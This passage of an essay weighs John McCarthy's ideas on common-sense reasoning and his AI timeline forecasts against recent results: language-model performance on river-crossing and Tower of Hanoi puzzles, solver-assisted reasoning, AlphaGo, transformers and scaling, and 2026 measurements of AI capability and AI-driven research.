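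To test the method, they fixed the capacity of the original boat at two. For the boat that carries three, they added a subclass of boats with an adjustable capacity. For the oars, they added a rule that the people in a rowboat may not outnumber the oars in it. TAL-C cannot reason about probability, so for the thieving cannibal they gave the boat a number that starts at 1 and added a rule that multiplies it by 0.9 whenever a cannibal is alone on board. This treats every such trip as a separate risk and gives 0.66 for the standard solution. They did not remove or edit any part of the original general description for any of the 19 variants.

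That is a real advance on McCarthy's own axioms, though Gustafsson and Kvarnström defined the test in a way that helped them. They separated the general description from the particular problem, which they wrote anew for each variant. A version with four missionaries and four cannibals therefore counts as a new problem and needs no change to the general description. They also wrote extra instructions for the search, such as picking up any oar that is available. Some variants were too vague to translate without deciding what they meant. In one of McCarthy's variants, the cannibals do not get hungry if the strongest missionary rows fast enough, and Gustafsson and Kvarnström chose to make the cannibals hungry as soon as that missionary leaves the boat.

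Their software found plans for 17 variants. The other two, one with four missionaries and four cannibals and one with missionaries who cannot row, have no solution. The software could not prove this because a user has to specify the plan's length in advance. In every case, people had read the English sentence and decided what it meant.

### Language models and the river-crossing dispute

McCarthy left out the step from English to logic, partly because he did not yet have a suitable logical language to translate into. He thought English already had good elaboration tolerance for readers with human background knowledge. A large language model accepts the added sentence in English, so nobody has to edit the axioms, but whether the model draws the right consequences remains an open question.

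In 2024, three of the best models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, generally failed on a set of problems that included several of McCarthy's variants, such as the one where only one missionary and one cannibal can row. They failed even after people pointed out their mistakes. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did better but still had notable limitations.

A year later, a close variant of the puzzle became the subject of a public dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs, and three people for larger groups. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator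 checked every move.

Most models collapsed at three pairs, where the solution has eleven moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake as early as the fourth move. The same model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. That explanation is weaker for three pairs and a boat that holds two, because that is the size of the textbook puzzle.

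The original tests also included six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these cases have no solution, so models scored zero on them whatever they answered. Lawsen also said the models had correctly recognized the impossible cases, but offered no transcripts showing this. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that the models still collapsed at three. The reply is fair on this point, because the failures at three pairs can still count as evidence against the models even with the impossible cases excluded.

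McCarthy had once made the opposite mistake about a boat of the same size. He wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. In September 2003 he added a note that Joohyung Lee had shown this to be wrong. In Amarel's notation, one solution is:

551 → 520 → 531 → 500 → 521 → 220 → 331 → 030 → 041 → 010 → 021 → 000

The Apple puzzle is slightly stricter than McCarthy's because it matters which agent belongs to which actor. On any bank with an agent, every actor present needs their own agent there, so actors never outnumber agents there. If the agents become missionaries and the actors cannibals, any solution to the Apple puzzle also solves McCarthy's. With a boat for three, both puzzles can be solved with at most five of each. McCarthy gave the limit as four. The Apple tests included puzzles with more than five of each, which have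 no solution.

### Understanding a change and searching for a plan

McCarthy's mistake helps to separate understanding a change to the puzzle from working out its consequences. He understood what it means for a boat to carry three people but was wrong about what follows, because finding that out takes a search through the possible crossings. A model can fail a changed puzzle by misunderstanding the change or by getting its consequences wrong, and a score for complete solutions does not distinguish the two.

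The replication study *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used only solvable river crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro made ten attempts at each size. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

The length of the solution therefore matters less than the number of choices. With a boat for four, two pairs can row over and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. For 100 pairs that takes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings, but a solver that has found the pattern doesn't need to search. With five pairs and a boat for three, the solver has to find the few safe moves among many unsafe ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with a boat for two, where the models in the Apple tests had failed.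 Because the replication used a different model, it does not show that the earlier failures were an artifact.

Some of those failures may have come from trouble understanding the rules. Shojaee and colleagues published part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about a crossing with only two pairs, in which the model first treated the constraint as unclear and then wrongly identified a violation. Misunderstanding a rule is closer to McCarthy's concern than failing to find a solution by search.

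The Tower of Hanoi is difficult because the solver must carry out a known method without a slip. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, so they didn't have to write out all 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct program, though the number of trials was small. But length limits cannot explain all the failures. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the models in the Apple tests typically went wrong after 40 or 50. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still saw failures at about eight disks when they asked for only a few moves at a time.

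Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including river crossing. Accuracy was high on small versions but then fell abruptly, often by more than half. They took this as a sign that the models used brittle rules of thumb, because the accuracy of a real algorithm would decline gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi suggests another explanation. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, it completes n disks with probability of about p^(2ⁿ − 1). At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, that is 88 percent for seven disks, 36 percent for ten and under 2 percent for twelve. A solver that follows the right algorithm but makes rare mistakes would therefore also show a seemingly sudden drop in accuracy.

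These experiments barely test elaboration tolerance, because they change only the number of disks or pairs, not the rules, and McCarthy counted such changes among the easier ones. The paired scenarios of Li and colleagues, where a small edit removes the reason for an action, are closer to McCarthy's variants.

### Leaving the search to a logical solver

The Apple researchers did not let the models use tools because they wanted to measure unaided reasoning. For McCarthy's purposes, the search was never the hard part, since a student could program it. It would be natural to have a language model interpret the problem and a logical solver do the search.

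Ishay and Lee (2026) tested this arrangement in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*. Lee is the same Joohyung Lee who had corrected McCarthy about the boat. The model writes a program in answer set programming, a nonmonotonic logical language in which the rule about birds takes one line: X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is a penguin. A solver runs the program and returns the result or an error message, and the model then accepts the result or revises the program. The instructions are the same for every kind of problem and include no worked examples. In Ishay and Lee's earlier work, people had to write prompts or background knowledge for each type of task.

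Using the solver raised average accuracy across five models and six sets of problems from 51.3 to 78.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 62.9 to 93.9 percent. The gains were largest on problems that required a lot of search. On a set of logic-grid puzzles that included very large ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 32.3 to 97.7 percent. On a set of nonmonotonic problems that asked whether a conclusion holds in every acceptable model of the facts, the average rose from 59.0 to 90.5 percent. On another set, where the text states which rule takes priority, the models did slightly better without the solver. OpenAI's o4-mini also got worse at a planning task with the solver, falling from 81.0 to 72.7 percent. The models date from 2025, so the gains may be different for current ones.

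Ishay and Lee found that the chance to revise mattered most, more than the language reference guide they supplied. Editing an axiom, the brain surgery McCarthy complained about, was a problem because somebody had to understand the whole program and know what to change. If a language model can do that, or write a new program for each variant, the logical notation itself needs less elaboration tolerance.

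The six sets of problems do not include the missionaries and cannibals, so they do not show how such a system would handle the oars or the thief. A solver can detect that a program contradicts itself or has no solution, but it cannot check whether the program matches what the person who posed the problem meant. If the model writes down a single risk of theft when the person meant a separate risk for each trip, the solver will correctly compute 0.9 from a program that misstates the problem.

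## The forecast and the progress of deep learning

By 2007 McCarthy had been saying for thirty years that AI would take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found the estimate in a 1977 article, in which McCarthy also said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Another article reported the same range for domestic robots in 1978, and by 1981 Marvin Minsky was quoting it as four to 400.

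McCarthy had started out more hopeful. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, quoted in *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, predicted that a carefully chosen group would make a significant advance on at least one of AI's main problems in one summer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he called that hope "very much over optimistic". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but this is a second-hand account from 25 years later.

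If McCarthy did think so in 1963, he had changed his mind by 1973, when he wrote in the memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program likely to produce it "in a specific time". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists that Muehlhauser cites, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years.

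### Four versions of the forecast

McCarthy repeated the estimate several times in the 2000s, partly in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI by 2029. Versions of it appear in an online exchange, Sawyer and McCarthy's *The Reality Club* (2002); in the 2004 slides; in McCarthy's slides from about 2006, *Dartmouth and Beyond*; and last in the 2007 abstract.

| | On the date | On new ideas |
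|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Five or 500 years, "although I doubt it will take that long" | Fundamental conceptual advances "are required" |
| 2004 | "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." | "Most likely" needed |
| About 2006 | "The wrong question"; five or 500 years | "Probably necessary" |
| 2007 | Five or five hundred years, but "inclined to bet on this 21st century" | "Almost certainly needed" |

In the slides from about 2006, McCarthy said that human-level AI would come when someone solved certain basic problems, and noted that biologists worked out the genetic code 100 years after Mendel. He said that anyone who insisted on a date should begin by guessing when researchers would understand nonmonotonic reasoning in general.

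The 2007 abstract makes four claims. One is that human-level AI will come. This claim has no deadline, so the arrival of human-level AI would confirm it, but no delay could refute it. Another is McCarthy's inclination to bet on this century, a bet he wins if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2100. At even odds, that inclination implies a probability above one half. A win would be weak evidence that the forecast was good, because someone who put the chance at 51 percent would have made the same bet as someone who put it at 99 percent.

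The claim that nobody can reliably predict when human-level AI will arrive is about what people could know in 2007, so the fair test is the record of those who named dates. A single correct date would not refute it, since with enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. But Kurzweil's 2029 now looks much less rash than it did to McCarthy. If it proves correct, that would be hard to attribute entirely to luck, because Kurzweil relied on the growth of computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal. Whether McCarthy was right that new ideas were needed depends on what counts as a new idea.

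McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years cannot be scored, because he did not say how likely any part of it was. If the two numbers are hard limits and every year between them is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, 19 years after the paper, is (19 − 5)/(500 − 5), or about 3 percent. If each doubling of the waiting time is equally likely instead, the chance is ln(19/5)/ln(500/5), or about 29 percent. By the end of 2100, the two figures are 18 and 63 percent. Only the second assumption is compatible with his bet on this century, so the bet is better evidence of what he expected than the range is.

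McCarthy's range also stayed the same from 1977 to 2007. Someone with even a rough date in mind would have predicted a shorter wait in 2007. McCarthy thought the date depended on when somebody had the right idea, so the thirty years that had passed were no reason to expect it sooner.

*Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (Goertzel, 2007), printed just before McCarthy's essay in the journal, was more hopeful. Goertzel considered Kurzweil's plan to emulate the human brain plausible, but proposed an alternative in which AI systems learn in virtual worlds. A summary by Proulx (2007) gives the example of talking parrots that would learn language from thousands of users in the online world Second Life. Goertzel thought Kurzweil was too confident about dates and wanted confidence intervals, but concluded that human-level AI might be achievable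 within our lifetimes. He was right that AI could learn language from very many people, though language models learned it mostly from what people had already written.

### Why McCarthy would not give a date

In the 2004 slides, McCarthy asked whether more of the same would lead to human-level AI: computers 1,000 times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural nets. He answered "No." He also said that AI had no Moore's law of its own, with performance doubling every two years.

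McCarthy had never considered hardware the main obstacle. In a passage that Brooks quotes, the Dartmouth proposal already attributed the difficulty to people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of their machines. In 2007 McCarthy wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needed far more computation than a person to do a task equally well, its designers did not understand the mechanisms involved.

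The deep-learning methods that worked needed far more powerful hardware than McCarthy thought necessary. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, could do about 160 million arithmetic operations per second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, required roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a Cray-1 about 60 million years. This does not prove McCarthy wrong. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so a better program might need far less computation, but nobody has found one.

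In the paper, McCarthy said that the largest qualitative gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules and estimates that guide a search towards promising steps. The speed of computers disguised the gap, because a machine can examine millions of useless possibilities in the time a person takes to consider a few good ones. In 1959 he had proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would accept heuristics as sentences. Almost forty years later, he wrote, neither he nor anyone else had started on that part. Ideally, a general reasoning program would take advice about a problem and then run perhaps a twentieth as fast as a program written specially for that problem.

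### Go without explicit subpositions

The board game Go was McCarthy's favorite example of this weakness. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) attributed the poor play of Go programs to their inability to split a problem into parts, think about each part separately and then consider how the parts interact. For example, if a board has four separate fights with 1,000 possible continuations each, studying them one at a time means considering 4,000 continuations, whereas treating the board as a whole means considering 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations. In 2007 he still called this a "scandalous weakness" that AI would overcome sooner or later.

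In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It used two kinds of neural network. A policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. This network learned first from about 30 million positions in human games and then by playing against versions of itself. A value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position.

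AlphaGo used these estimates to steer a search. At each position in its search tree, it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that the policy network considers likely but that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n(a) grows, so Q(a) gradually outweighs the policy network's probability. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. It then passed the average back up the tree and, after many rounds, played the move it had tried most often.

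Both networks are heuristics in McCarthy's sense, learned from examples without any sentences of advice. They also reduced search. AlphaGo's developers reported that in an earlier match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. The program did not explicitly divide the board into subpositions. Its networks did process small patches of the board before combining them, which may partly serve the same purpose, but nobody had to specify where one fight ended and another began.

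McCarthy's diagnosis was therefore wrong about what a program needs to win, but it may still identify a real weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on similar principles, and by 2023 the opponent was winning more than 97 percent of their games. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. Human players learned the same trick. A person who thought about that group separately would probably have seen the threat, and would need only one warning.

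### Bigger networks or new ideas?

Language models came out of a different line of work. In 2017 a team made up mostly of Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and from that list it computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one word, it compares the word's query with the keys of the words it can draw on and takes a weighted average of their values:

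new information = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of the keys. In the earlier sentence about the trophy that is too big for its case, "it" can take most of its information from "trophy". The weights are different for every sentence, so no programmer decides in advance which words matter to which. A transformer can also process all the words of a training text at once, which makes it practical to train on very large amounts of data.

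In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a transformer's prediction error falls smoothly with the amount of computation used in training, C, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). By that formula, the factor of 1,000 that McCarthy dismissed lowers the error by about 29 percent. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a lower error can do, and models gained surprisingly many abilities as their error fell. GPT-3, for example, could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input.

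Reasoning models followed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures clearly sped up around then, though possibly less on tasks where correctness is hard to verify.

A critic of McCarthy can argue that deep learning progressed through more of the same, an approach he had considered and wrongly rejected. Researchers were already training neural networks in essentially the same way in the 1980s, and networks of 2004 and 2026 differ mostly in their size, their data and the computers that train them.

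In McCarthy's defense, he was talking about bigger versions of the networks he knew, and enlarging those alone would not have produced a modern language model. The transformer was a new design. Using one network trained on general text for almost any task was also new, and it fits his remark that neural nets would have to become more general. Epoch AI's timing also suggests that a change of method, as well as size, sped up progress. Even by McCarthy's own account, an idea does not have to look deep to count. In *AI will be simple*, he imagined a textbook explaining AI after 200 years of work, and said the hardest part to write would be why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier.

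The defense is right that new ideas were needed. McCarthy wanted ideas about how to represent common-sense knowledge, but the ideas behind deep learning's progress were mostly about how to get a network to learn from more data with more computation. With those ideas, the scale he had dismissed became useful.

The progress of deep learning was far from what McCarthy expected, as his comments on machine learning show. In the Computer History Museum interview, he said that learning programs mainly learned to tell things apart, and that none would learn a concept such as secrecy from experience. He recommended a problem by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which two people plan a birthday present for a third and must not discuss it in front of that person. He was not sure that anyone had tried to write down all the facts needed to solve it. A current language model can explain why the two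 should keep quiet and hide the present, although it learned about secrecy from text by people who already had the concept.

### Late 2026 by McCarthy's criteria

One of McCarthy's criteria was learning from books. McCarthy (2005) observed in *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Language models now learn a great deal of every science that way, well enough to write the computer-checked proofs described earlier. They can also use a book that was not in their training data. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

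Independence is harder to judge. The 2004 slides required that an agent not depend on people to revise its concepts when it meets new experiences or problems. A language model can revise its conclusions within a conversation and keep notes for later, but what it learns this way does not normally change its weights, which developers update by training the model again.

However, AI systems do more and more of that development work themselves. In 2007 McCarthy thought that an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that the field had not reached the level where this could begin. It may have reached that level now. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible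 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

Progress is slower on the criterion of a human-scale robot. McCarthy's paper considered the problems that people might give such a robot, and his 2004 examples included finding a bunch of keys in a pocket and taking them out. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. In the same month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded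 in 61 of 100 attempts. A production line is close to a bounded informatic situation because engineers have decided which parts will arrive and where they go, whereas a robot servant would have to work in kitchens that were not set up for it.

On software tasks, AI now has something like the Moore's law that McCarthy said it lacked. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

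The same study included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so part of the gap may be a delay in progress on such tasks.

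Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm". McCarthy's distinction helps explain it. To reward a model automatically for correct answers, someone first has to define what counts as correct, which makes the task a bounded problem. No one has such a definition for choosing a research direction, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

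### Has human-level AI arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. No person is expert in everything or free of mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to require either of a machine before calling it intelligent. The argument has become stronger since then. The best models write proofs and software that few people could produce, and they can discuss nearly any subject. Mistakes like the one about the car wash do not settle the matter, because people also make systematic errors on simple questions.

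However, a program can have a high average score and still lack an ability that almost every adult has, such as tidying an unfamiliar room or learning a new job over several months without being retrained. Kapoor and colleagues also object on practical grounds to judging AI by its test results. They argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on people and organizations than on further gains in capability. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of AI's effects, but it does not bear on whether a program is as capable as a person.

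Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare the machine with, and on which tasks. Chen and his colleagues do not require the machine to have a body, but McCarthy's goal included success in the physical world, and he expected "smart robot servants" to be among the results. By his standard, human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026. AI fell short most clearly in physical work in unfamiliar places and in open-ended judgment, though the best models already did better than most people on many problems that could be stated in writing and checked.
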